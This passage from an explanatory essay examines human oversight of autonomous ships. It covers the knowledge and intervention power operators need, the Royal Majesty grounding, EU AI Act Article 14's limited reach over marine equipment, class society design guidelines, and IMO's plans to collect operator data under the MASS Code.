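*Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general test of whether a person can really oversee a system. The person needs "epistemic access", meaning enough knowledge to understand what the system is doing, and "causal power", meaning the ability to intervene. *Royal Majesty*'s officers could have steered away from the shoal at any time, but did not know they needed to. A supervisor who watches a ship's parallel copy after the link has failed may know what the ship is doing but can't change it.

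*How Can We Keep Humans in Control of Autonomous Systems?* (Aarset, 2026) describes a related idea, meaningful human control, which also includes the authority to decide. IMO has dealt with authority by making one master responsible, and with causal power by specifying the override in some detail. It has been much vaguer about knowledge, and the test does not establish how much knowledge is sufficient.

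European law will not soon settle what operators of autonomous ships must know. As Saghafian and colleagues summarise it, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk AI have access to its capabilities and limitations, can detect and address problems, avoid relying on it too much, and can stop it. But Article 14 does not apply directly to marine equipment, which the Act largely leaves to a separate EU directive. The European Commission only has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules under that directive. Makers of marine equipment are therefore not bound by the Act's original date of August 2027 for high-risk AI in regulated products, or by the date a year later that the Commission proposed in 2025.

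Class societies could supply the detail that IMO left out. DNV's *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea* stresses that safety under the Code depends on the ship, the remote operations centre, the link between them and the people at both ends. DNV also publishes a competence standard for operators of remote control centres, but such a standard can only be as specific as the information operators get about their ship. In 2021, Rødseth and colleagues compared the design guidelines of five class societies and the Norwegian Maritime Authority. All but Lloyd's Register's called for a description of how people and automation divide responsibility. Several did not explicitly require the designer to document how functions take account of the system's own condition, such as the loss of a sensor. Without that documentation, operators can hardly learn how their ship behaves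 when it loses its radar.

IMO has some years to find out what operators need to know before the Code becomes binding. Its Maritime Safety Committee planned to re-establish a working group in December 2026 to design the experience-building phase, which will include a standard form for collecting data. The Code already calls for ships to keep logs detailed enough to reconstruct automated decisions, and to keep them for at least 30 days. If operators also recorded on the form what they believed was wrong when they intervened, IMO could compare their answers with the logs and see which subsystems operators misunderstood.
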